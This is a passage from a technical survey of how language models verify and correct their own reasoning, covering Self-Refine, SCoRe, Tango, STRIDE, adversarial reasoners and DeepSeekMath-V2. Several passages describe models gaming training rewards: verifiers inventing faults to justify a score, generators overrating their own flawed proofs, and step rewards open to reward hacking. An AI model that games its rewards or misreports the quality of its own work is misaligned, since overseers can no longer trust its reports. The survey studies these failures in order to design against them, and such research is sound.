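Huang and colleagues tested this version with GPT-5-mini on 1,000 graded solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. It accepted 85.0% of the correct proofs and 18% of the incorrect ones. A single check accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs and about 34% of the incorrect ones (the second figure is implied by the paper's combined accuracy score). If half of the submitted proofs were correct, about 82% of the proofs this version accepted would be correct, compared with 73% for the single check. If only 5% were correct, those figures would fall to about 20%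 and 12%, so most accepted proofs would still be wrong.

These figures may overstate how many correct proofs are lost. The researchers reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected although the graders had marked them correct. They concluded that ten of the proofs had a serious mistake the graders had missed, six had a minor one, and only four had been rejected for nonsensical objections. For Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. A single bad objection is enough to reject a correct proof, so pessimism suits a verifier whose objections are usually sound.

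They also used the method to help Gemini 3 Pro solve the six problems of the 2025 Olympiad. Here the program sent rejected proofs back for revision, so the gain didn't come from selection alone. The model scored 13 of 42 points alone, 17 with up to 12 repeated checks of the whole proof, and 22 with the progressive version. The progressive version used almost eight times as many tokens as the model alone, and the repeated checks about ten times as many. The score on one problem fell from 6 points to 4 with either kind of checking. Six problems are too few to measure the gain precisely, and the researchers didn't test the model alone with the same number of tokens.

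## Can a language model criticise its own work?

A language model can serve as both generator and discriminator without extra training. A program can ask the model for an answer, ask it what is wrong with that answer, then ask for a better one. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model receives no outside information, such as a test result or a hint that the answer was wrong.

### The Self-Refine loop

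In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used three prompts to have a model write a draft, give feedback on it and rewrite it. The feedback is meant to point to a specific passage and propose a specific change. The rewriting prompt includes the earlier drafts and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The feedback and rewriting steps repeat up to four times. In one example, a model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. Its feedback was that the loop was slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better, and the next draft used the formula.

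The loop worked well for writing. When GPT-4 revised its replies in a conversation, judges preferred the revised reply to the original 74.6% of the time. When it had to fit 20 to 30 given words into a sentence, its score rose from 15 to 45. Specific feedback mattered most for rewriting a text to reverse its sentiment, where ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. It mattered much less for speeding up programs, where ChatGPT scored 27.5 with specific feedback and 24.8 with none.

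Criticising and revising its own answers raised GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 92.9% to 93.1% and didn't improve GPT-3.5's at all. ChatGPT solved only 74.8% of the problems, but its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

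### Taking away the answer key

Some earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction on reasoning tasks too. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced several of these gains to the use of an answer key. A program checked each answer against the key and stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right, so the model could change only wrong answers. The researchers ran up to two rounds of self-correction with the key and without it.

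| | One answer | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The common-sense questions have five options each. Someone who used the answer key only to identify GPT-3.5's wrong answers, then guessed among the remaining options, would on average correct half of them within two rounds. This would raise the score from 75.8% to 87.9%, so most of the apparent self-correction required no understanding of what was wrong.

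Without the key, revision can do harm. If a model is right with probability $p$, and a revision fixes a share $f$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of its right ones, accuracy changes by

$$(1 - p)f - ps.$$

Revision improves accuracy only if $f/s$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's initial accuracy, $f$ is the fraction of wrong answers it corrects, and $s$ is the fraction of right answers it makes wrong. GPT-4, with an initial accuracy of 95.5%, would have to correct wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong. The required ratio rises with initial accuracy, so a better generator needs a much more reliable critic.

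The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so a difference of a point or two means little. GPT-4-Turbo lost between 0.5 and 3 points after two rounds, depending on the task and the wording of the feedback prompt. Llama-2 clearly got worse, with its mathematics score falling from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5%.

Huang and colleagues also questioned the Self-Refine result on writing a sentence that includes given words. The original prompts gave the model fuller instructions for feedback than for the first draft. With those prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8 in a single call, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. Debate between copies of a model also did worse than majority voting with the same number of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's solutions reached 83.0%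 on grade-school mathematics after nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disagrees, and reports that self-correction works if the temperature is zero and the prompt doesn't suggest that the answer is wrong. The paper covers four models and six datasets but gives no error bars. These conditions aren't always sufficient. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at a temperature of zero, with a prompt that allowed for the answer being right or wrong, and accuracy still fell.

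### Self-critique against a sound checker

Puzzles let researchers compare a model's criticism with a program's. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24. In graph colouring, it must colour each point in a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it must plan how to rearrange blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same kind of problem with unfamiliar names.

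GPT-4 proposed a solution and then, in a separate query, judged and criticised it, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, a conventional program that makes no mistakes judged the solutions. Its feedback either only marked the solution as wrong or identified the first error. In the last version, GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the original question up to 15 times, until the program accepted an answer.

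| Problems solved | One answer | GPT-4's critique | Program: "wrong" | Program: first error | Program: no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Checking a graph colouring only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each connection, yet GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct colourings, often because it described connections that weren't there. It judged 72.4% of colourings correctly, less than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting them all. The self-critique loop therefore discarded good solutions and often ended with bad ones. Self-critique helped in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of wrong ones.

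Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came mostly from many guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the feedback hardly mattered. That fits three of the four puzzles, but in Blocksworld the model solved 87% of the problems when told its first error, compared with 60% when told only that its answer was wrong and 68% with no feedback.

These results are dated, since all the models are from 2023 or earlier. Newer reasoning models often check their work without being asked. But in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues cite analyses in which most of this checking had little effect on the final answer, and write that even the most powerful models often can't reliably verify their own outputs. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) still describes self-feedback as brittle and mostly suited to large models that already reason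 well.

*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated self-correction converges as the model becomes less uncertain. However, a model can also become certain of a wrong answer. Researchers have since moved away from seeking a single yes-or-no answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) analyses the question task by task, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes work that separately counts the right answers a model keeps and the wrong answers it fixes.

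### Noticing a flaw and putting it into words

A model might be able to detect that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured the difference between these two abilities in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models on human examples of several tasks at once, including summarising one aspect of a passage, judging whether a summary had a flaw, and writing a critique. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

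To compare these abilities on one scale, they measured the quality of the answers that each ability selects:

- **Generation:** take one answer.
- **Discrimination:** draw two answers and keep the one that the model rates less likely to have a flaw.
- **Critique:** draw two answers, have the model criticise each, and keep the one whose critique people consider less serious.

If there are no ties, a perfect judge of two answers would pick one that beats a fresh answer 75% of the time. Both kinds of selection generally beat taking a single answer, except when a model couldn't do the task at all.

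For summaries, discrimination did better than critique, and the gap stayed about the same as models grew. Discrimination also did better on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, while critique did better on addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues take the gap on summaries to mean that models have relevant knowledge they don't express in critiques. This is plausible, particularly since the critique method had help from people who could dismiss bad objections. But they also suggest a less interesting cause, which is that a model might recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries tend to have more flaws. This would help it judge a summary without finding any particular flaw in it.

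The larger models could use their own critiques to improve their summaries if the program first selected the most helpful critique from several. Generating eight rewrites without a critique and keeping the best one appeared to work even better.

People benefited more clearly from the model's critiques. Saunders and colleagues asked them to list the flaws in summaries, with or without eight critiques from the model. In summaries written by the model, people found flaws in 54% without help and 78% with it. In other summaries, a human writer had planted a flaw to mislead the reader. People found 27% of these planted flaws without help and 45% with it, and the writers considered about the same share of their objections valid (73% without help and 71% with it). The summaries weren't very hard to check, so the study didn't test whether critiques help with harder tasks, where people most need help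 overseeing AI.

### The consensus game

If a model's answers and judgements disagree, we can also look for a compromise between them. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Consensus Game* without training the model. They treated it as two players in a game, a generator that gives answers and a discriminator that judges them. A coin flip decides whether the generator should send a correct or an incorrect answer from a fixed list. The discriminator sees the answer but not the coin, and guesses which kind the generator was supposed to send. Both players get one point if the guess is right.

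The players score highest when they agree on which answers count as correct, even if those answers are false. For example, if the question is where Barack Obama was born, they could win every time by treating "Nairobi" as correct and "Honolulu" as incorrect. The game therefore penalises both players for moving away from the language model's original probabilities.

Suppose the only candidates are Honolulu and Chicago. The model chooses Chicago 60% of the time when asked for a correct answer, and Honolulu 60% of the time when asked for an incorrect one. But when it judges the answers, it gives Honolulu a 90% chance of being correct and Chicago 10%. If the coin lands on "correct", the players can expect 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 points, which is worse than guessing at random.

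After round $t$, the generator updates the probability of each answer $y$ to be proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{Q(y) + \lambda \log \pi_1(y)}{1/(\eta t) + \lambda}\right).$$

Here $\pi_1(y)$ is the original probability and $Q(y)$ is half the average probability, over the rounds so far, that the discriminator guesses right when it sees $y$. The penalty strength $\lambda$ and the learning rate $\eta$ are both 0.1. After one round, $Q$ is 0.45 for Honolulu and 0.05 for Chicago, and the generator's probability of choosing Honolulu rises from 40% to 50.9%. The denominator is large at first, which keeps the two answers nearly equally likely. It shrinks with each round, so the difference between them has more effect. The discriminator updates its guesses in the same way, using the generator's probabilities. After 5,000 rounds, the generator chooses Honolulu about 99% of the time when asked for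 a correct answer.

The game settles on Honolulu because the model was more confident when judging answers than when generating them. If the reverse had been true, the game could have settled on Chicago. The method finds the answer that best reconciles the model's outputs in the two roles, and it can't correct an error that appears in both.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy for the larger model. The "adjusted generator" ranks answers by the game's starting probabilities, which take into account how likely the model is to give each answer when asked for a wrong one.

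| Benchmark | Generator | Discriminator | Adjusted generator | After the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 41.7% | 41.9% | 41.7% | 45.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 51.9% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 61.4% |
| RACE-High (reading) | 47.9% | 55.1% | 58.9% | 62.8% |
| HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) | 60.2% | 69.2% | 57.9% | 61.1% |

On ARC-Challenge, the smaller model reached 58.3% with the game, ahead of the 56.0% reported for a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. But for the larger model, the adjustment made before the game accounts for 7.4 of the 9.5 points gained on ARC-Challenge and 11 of the 14.9 on RACE-High. On HHH, the discriminator alone did much better than the game with its standard settings. On grade-school mathematics, the game scored 23.0% and a majority vote among the same 20 solutions scored 22.5%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. *Truth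 or Deceit?* (2024) later criticised the paper for not formally defining the game and proposed a Bayesian version.

### Shared errors and self-preference

One false belief can lead a model both to give a wrong answer and to approve it, as in the earlier example of Australia's capital. Saunders and colleagues trained one network for both roles so that the critic would have all the generator's knowledge of its mistakes, but the critic would also lack any knowledge the generator lacked. These shared gaps could explain why ChatGPT approved most of its wrong mathematics and why debate between copies of one model gave weak results. A simpler explanation for both is that these models were bad at checking anyone's mathematics. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare how often a model accepts its own mistakes with how often it accepts equally subtle mistakes by other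 models. Neither the Self-Refine results nor Huang and colleagues' include that comparison.

Self-preference is a different problem, in which a judge favours its own output over equally good work from elsewhere. It could have affected part of the Self-Refine evaluation, where Madaan and colleagues used GPT-4 as a stand-in for human judges on several tasks and put its agreement with people at between 68% and 82%. When GPT-4 was also the generator, it had written its revisions to satisfy its own feedback, so it might be expected to favour them. People also compared a subset of the outputs blind, which gives some protection against this bias. A model can also judge its own work too harshly, as GPT-4 did when it rejected nearly all its correct graph colourings.

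### Training a model to correct itself

The results so far come mostly from prompting. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether training could do better. The starting model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved 52.6% of a set of competition-style mathematics problems on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. On the second attempt, it corrected wrong answers to 4.6% of the problems and replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

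The researchers first tried fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections. Training only on examples where the model had corrected a wrong answer made matters worse, and accuracy fell by 14.2 points between the first and second attempts. None of these examples showed the model leaving a right answer unchanged. When the researchers added examples that did, accuracy rose by 0.4 points on the second attempt. Another method, which paired wrong solutions with right ones, produced a gain of 1.8 points. When the researchers added pairs of right solutions, the model scored 55.0% on both attempts and did not correct or spoil any answers on the second. Fine-tuning also taught the model to correct a fixed set of old mistakes, and it became worse at correcting new mistakes of its own.

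SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on attempts the model generates during training. An answer key supplies the reward during training but isn't available afterwards. If the reward depended only on the final answer, the model could earn it by improving its first attempt and then repeating it. The first stage of training therefore rewards correct second attempts while keeping first attempts close to those of the original model. The second stage rewards both attempts, with a bonus for improvement between them.

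SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points on the mathematics problems and 9.1 points on a set of programming problems. The original model lost 11.2 points on its second attempt at the mathematics problems, so the trained model must have gained about 4.4. Most of the improvement in mathematics therefore came from no longer making answers worse on balance. Still, Kumar and colleagues report that, after training, using some of the available samples for successive corrections worked better than using all of them for independent answers. Prompted self-correction had usually failed to show this advantage.

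### Rewarding verification alone

Chen and colleagues went further and stopped rewarding the model for solving problems. Their model answers a mathematics question several times, and a program labels each answer by comparing it with a reference. The model then receives a question and one of its own answers, and it earns a reward only if it correctly judges whether the answer is right. Half of the answers in each batch are correct, so the model can't do well by always giving the same verdict. The researchers leave out questions that the model always gets wrong.

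They trained three Qwen2.5 models this way for 1,000 steps and compared them with the same models trained for 1,000 steps to solve problems. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained to verify | Tokens per answer (solve / verify) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 / 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 / 1,936 |
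| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 / 1,152 |

The models trained to verify solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, with much shorter answers. Training to solve problems, however, did little to improve verification. When the smallest model judged solutions written by another model, its accuracy was 45.6% before training, 46.0% after training to solve and 62.3% after training to verify. For the largest model, the two kinds of training led to nearly the same accuracy, at 68.8% and 69.5%.

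Chen and colleagues suggest that a model trained to verify notices its mistakes as it works, and so makes fewer pointless checks. To test this, they inserted mistakes into partly finished solutions and asked the models to continue. The model trained to verify recovered more often than the original model or the one trained to solve problems. Another possibility is that judging an answer often involves working it out again, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards good problem-solving.

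On one benchmark, either kind of training improved the smallest model only slightly. Its score with a majority vote among its answers rose from 52.2% before any training to 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to verify. For the largest model, training to verify did clearly worse than training to solve on the 2025 edition of AIME, a hard mathematics contest, scoring 11.7% compared with 18.1%. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave 17.7% on that contest and the best average of any method, 40.3%. DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs, was also trained to do both, with rewards for accurately assessing its own work.

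Chen and colleagues did not test larger models or subjects other than mathematics. Their training still depends on an outside source of truth, because it needs reference answers to label the model's attempts.

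## What happens when generator and verifier are trained together?

A verifier that doesn't learn becomes less useful as the generator improves. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 50 are right, 45 contain an obvious mistake and 5 contain a subtle one. The verifier catches every obvious mistake and misses every subtle one, so it accepts 10% of wrong answers. Training the generator on these verdicts makes the accepted kinds of answer more common. Once the obvious mistakes have disappeared, about 91 answers in 100 are right and 9 contain a subtle mistake. The verifier now accepts all the wrong answers as well as the right ones, so every answer earns the same reward and the generator stops learning.

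Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured this decline in a model that makes images and also judges whether they match the prompt. They kept the judge fixed and trained the model to make images that the judge scored highly. The correlation between the judge's scores and those of three outside scoring models fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator changed. They also updated the judge every 2,000 steps on new images that it had labelled itself. The correlation recovered after each update, but its peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

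Experiments with language models support the same conclusion. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that a frozen verifier made more errors as the generator improved, and that freezing the verifier lowered results on all five benchmarks. In *$V_1$* (2026), a model learned both to write programs and to compare pairs of them. Practising on its latest programs gave better results on every benchmark than practising on programs collected before training.

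A frozen verifier can still help if its judgement isn't used as the reward. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, a frozen verifier that only supplied comments improved even a generator that had stopped benefiting from standard reinforcement learning.

A verifier trained alongside the generator can stay up to date, but someone or something has to label the generator's new answers. The designs below differ mainly in where those labels come from.

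### Tango: step verdicts from an answer key

*RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains two language models in turn, with three updates to the generator for each update to the verifier. The generator solves a mathematics problem in separate steps. The verifier comments on each step, marks it correct or incorrect, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution.

The verifier earns 1 point if its overall verdict agrees with the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. Nobody labels the individual steps. The hope is that a verifier trained to get the overall verdict right will learn to judge the steps accurately too.

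The generator receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. If its solution has $K$ steps, it also receives $+1/K$ for each step that the verifier marks correct and $-1/K$ for each step marked incorrect. Dividing by $K$ removes the incentive to add steps to collect more reward. With the main training algorithm, the weight on the step rewards decays from 0.1 to 0.001, partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking.

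At first, the verifier quickly learned to call every solution incorrect, which was usually accurate because the untrained generator made so many mistakes. Zha and colleagues fixed this by giving more weight to whichever kind of solution, correct or incorrect, was rarer. If 10 solutions in 100 are correct, each correct one counts three times as much as an incorrect one.

The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the verifier was Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker at mathematics. After 200 updates, the generator averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for the same model trained only on final answers. On four tests of other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles and questions about tables, it averaged 61.1%, compared with 57.6%. The paper also highlights that the AIME 2025 score doubled from 10% to 20%, a difference of only three problems out of 30.

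Tango's verifier learned to judge steps. On ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the errors, it scored 43.9 on average. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat version of the model it started from, scored 32.6, and the best process reward model of similar size scored 42.1. The verifier scored higher than that reward model on the two harder sets of problems but lower on the two easier ones.

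In a smaller experiment, the models had to join the last letters of the words in a list, a task where a program can check every step. The generator also received rewards based on the answer key, but when it was trained with a frozen, inaccurate verifier, it made no progress for the first 20 updates and finished below a generator trained with no verifier. When the generator was frozen instead, the verifier soon stopped improving.

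### STRIDE: comments instead of step rewards

Tango checks only the verifier's overall verdict against the answer key, so the verifier can misjudge steps without losing reward. Suppose a ten-step solution reaches the right answer, but the verifier wrongly marks six steps as incorrect. Another solution reaches a wrong answer, and the verifier marks every step as correct. The step rewards add up to −0.2 for the right solution and +1 for the wrong one, so they push the generator in the opposite direction from the answer key. *STRIDE* identifies this conflict as a source of training instability.

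STRIDE instead rewards only correct final answers and gives the generator the verifier's comments as text. Most of the training resembles Tango without the step rewards. But if every attempt at a problem fails and the verifier correctly identifies the failure, a program finds the first step the verifier marked wrong and prompts the generator to correct it using the verifier's comment. The program also prompts the generator for fresh continuations from earlier points in the solution, because the mistake may have started before the marked step.

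If a comment is misleading and all the new attempts fail, they all earn the same reward and the generator learns nothing from them. The paper claims that this guarantees "harmless policy improvement". That is too strong. A false comment can no longer cause a wrong answer to be rewarded, but an attempt can still earn the full reward by reaching the right answer through bad reasoning.

The table shows average scores after 200 generator updates. The results for Qwen without STRIDE come from the Tango paper.

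| | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other reasoning | Llama, mathematics | Llama, other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 25.8% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| RL on final answers | 37.0% | 57.6% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
| Tango | 46.1% | 61.1% | 33.5% | 52.3% |
| STRIDE | 51.1% | 64.9% | 36.0% | 54.2% |

These averages varied by about two points between training runs, so with Llama, Tango's advantage over ordinary RL could be noise. The large gains come from a single family of models.

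For Qwen, extra computation doesn't explain the gains. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, ordinary RL scored 74.6%, and at most 75.2% when given as much computing time as STRIDE. Tango scored 81.4% and STRIDE 84.6%. Adding step rewards back into STRIDE lowered its score modestly, to 82.6%, which supports the paper's diagnosis.

Restarting from several points accounts for much of STRIDE's gain. With these restarts but no comments, STRIDE scored 79.1%. When it restarted only at the failed step, it scored 78.5% with comments and 74.8% without them. The verifier still had to learn where to restart. Its accuracy at locating errors, as judged by GPT-5, rose from 8% early in training to 68% by the end. A version with an untrained, frozen verifier scored 75.2%, barely better than ordinary RL.

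### Generative Adversarial Reasoner: adding a GAN's reward

Tango and STRIDE both rely on an answer key. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) added another source of labels by also training the discriminator to distinguish the generator's reasoning from reference reasoning, as in a GAN.

The program cuts a long chain of reasoning into slices of up to about 320 tokens, ideally ending where a thought ends. The discriminator gives each slice 1 if it seems sound and 0 if it doesn't. The generator's reward is the share of slices that pass, plus 1 if the final answer is right. A correct answer with eight sound slices out of ten gets 1.8, and a wrong answer whose slices all pass gets 1.

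The discriminator's reward also has two parts. One is the standard GAN objective, with reference slices as the real samples. The other, with half the weight, rewards the discriminator when its slice scores agree with whether the final answer was right. Both measure soundness imperfectly, because a generated slice can be sound and a solution with one fatal error can contain many good slices. Before this joint training, the discriminator learned the task from judgements by OpenAI's o4-mini.

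In one training example, the generator was working out which numbers are the difference between the squares of two positive integers. Its solution listed all odd numbers and all multiples of 4. The discriminator correctly marked 4 as an exception, because the smaller integer would have to be zero. But it accepted all odd numbers, even though 1 fails for the same reason.

For their main experiments, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the generator and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family as the discriminator. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 54.0% to 61.3%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in both roles, it rose from 43.7% to 53.7%. Gains were smaller on easier tests, where the models already did well. For example, the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 94.3% to 94.8%.

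The comparison with the starting model overstates the discriminator's contribution, because part of the gain came from ordinary RL. The table breaks down the gain for the Qwen model.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| RL on final answers | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| With an off-the-shelf model as a frozen judge | 56.7% | 40.4% |
| With the fine-tuned discriminator, frozen | 58.6% | 42.0% |
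| Discriminator trained on agreement with final answers | 59.4% | 42.8% |
| Discriminator trained on the GAN objective | 60.2% | 43.3% |
| Discriminator trained on both | 61.3% | 44.3% |

Training the discriminator with the generator, instead of freezing it, added 2.7 points on AIME 2024 and 2.3 on AIME 2025. Each main result is an average over 30 runs, which reduces noise, but differences of about a point between versions may still be due to chance. Capping the discriminator's responses at 128 tokens kept joint training to 19 hours, compared with 16 for ordinary RL. Without the cap, joint training took 43 hours and did no better.

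In another experiment, the generator received no reward for final answers, only the discriminator's scores, and wrote just three slices per problem. It reached 57.7% on AIME 2024 after six hours of training, slightly better than ordinary RL after 16 hours. The generator's reward didn't use an answer key, but the pair still had outside help from o4-mini's judgements and the reference reasoning.

A generator can also learn style from the GAN objective. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator to distinguish the reasoning of Google's Gemini from DeepSeek's, then used it to train a generator. Human experts could tell the generator's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before this training and 55.9% of the time afterwards. A generator that imitates a strong model's reasoning may also reason better, but part of its reward comes from sounding like that model.

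### Learning from expert answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains a pair using only questions and expert answers. The discriminator, called a critic, tries to identify the expert's answer, and the generator earns reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. Both roles use the same language model, which reasons before it answers or judges.

In the simplest version, the discriminator sees one answer and labels it as the expert's or the generator's. As the generator improves, the discriminator has to guess, which makes the rewards random and training unstable. Cai and colleagues therefore show the discriminator both answers to the same question and allow it to declare a tie. The discriminator earns 0.55 points for a tie, the best of three values they tried, so it does better to declare one whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the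 expert's. The generator also gets partial credit for a tie, so it receives a steady reward when its answers are as good as the expert's.

They compared this method with fine-tuning on the expert answers, which is the usual way to use such data, and with RL that had access to a reliable verifier.

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | Expert-answer game | RL with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
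| General mathematics, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against expert poems, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | Not possible |

The game performed nearly as well as RL with a verifier on the number puzzle, where checking a proposed expression takes only simple arithmetic. The gap was wider on general mathematics, where checking an answer often means solving the problem again. For poetry, GPT-5 judged which poem was better, so that result shows only that the poems matched GPT-5's preferences.

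A discriminator trained to detect where an answer came from can push a generator towards a popular wrong answer, as an earlier example showed. The same objective works here because the expert answers are mostly right. In mathematics, comparing answers in pairs also makes the discriminator's task much easier. If the generator's answer matches the expert's, the discriminator has little basis for preferring either, and a tie makes sense. If the answers differ, one of them is probably wrong. The expert answer therefore serves largely as an answer key, although no program compares the two directly.

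Cai and colleagues found that the method needed several stabilising techniques. On general mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 41.3%. Without ties it scored 38.6%, and with the discriminator judging one answer at a time it scored 36.9%. The score fell most, to 35.4%, when they stopped mixing old answers into the discriminator's training. Mixing them in kept the discriminator from forgetting how to recognise the generator's earlier mistakes, although Pfau and Vinyals had tried something similar with GANs without success.

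### DeepSeekMath-V2: grading proofs

A proof often has no final answer to check, and a theorem can have many correct proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to grade complete proofs written in ordinary language. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof gets 0.

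The verifier lists any faults it finds in a proof and then gives a score $s'$. If the expert's score is $s$, the verifier earns $1 - |s' - s|$, provided it follows the required format. This reward has a loophole, because a verifier can invent faults in a bad proof and still earn full reward if its score is right.

The verifier could be rewarded for giving a proof the right score even if it invented faults to justify it, so Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, which judges whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. They trained it on experts' grades of the verifier's analyses, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. An analysis graded 0 for invented faults therefore gets no reward, even if its score is right. The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier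 gave those grades, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so they may exaggerate the improvement.

The generator learned to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. When it also had to assess its own proof, it tended to call it correct even if the verifier could easily find faults. Shao and colleagues therefore added a reward for honest self-assessment:

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z).$$

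$R_Y$ is the verifier's score $s$ for the proof. $R_Z$ is the accuracy of the generator's own score $s'$, calculated as $1 - |s' - s|$, multiplied by the meta-verification grade for the generator's analysis. The rewards below assume that the format is valid and the analysis gets full marks.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator claims 0 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
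| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

A generator that rates a worthless proof as perfect receives a reward of 0, while one that rates it as worthless receives 0.24. A generator that produces a correct proof and rates it as correct receives 1. The best strategy is therefore to fix as many faults as possible, then report any that remain.

The reward formula counts a self-assessment as accurate when it agrees with the verifier, so it encourages honesty only about flaws that the verifier can find. If the generator detects a fatal flaw in its proof that the verifier misses, it earns 1 for rating the proof perfect and at most 0.76 for rating it worthless.

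As the generator improved, its faults became harder for the verifier to find and for experts to label. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. If an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and a majority must confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
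4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives the check, the proof gets a 1.
5. The researchers discard any remaining proofs or send them to experts.

This relies on the fact that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. As with pessimistic verification, repeated analyses can't reveal a kind of fault that the verifier never recognises. A proof with such a fault gets a 1, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

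In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced expert labels entirely. The paper reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but gives no figures. The external ground truth is therefore a set of expert grades from earlier rounds, which the system extends to harder proofs through its own grading.

### Who graded the proofs

The verifier helped train the generator, so the verifier's scores are weak evidence of the generator's ability. The results graded by human experts are much more informative.

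| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | Human experts | Five of six problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Human experts | Four of six solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, a contest for undergraduates | Human experts | 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | Human experts | Ahead of Google's DeepThink on the basic half, "competitive" on the advanced half |
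| 91 in-house problems | Its own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad | Its own verifier | Higher scores with more rounds of revision |

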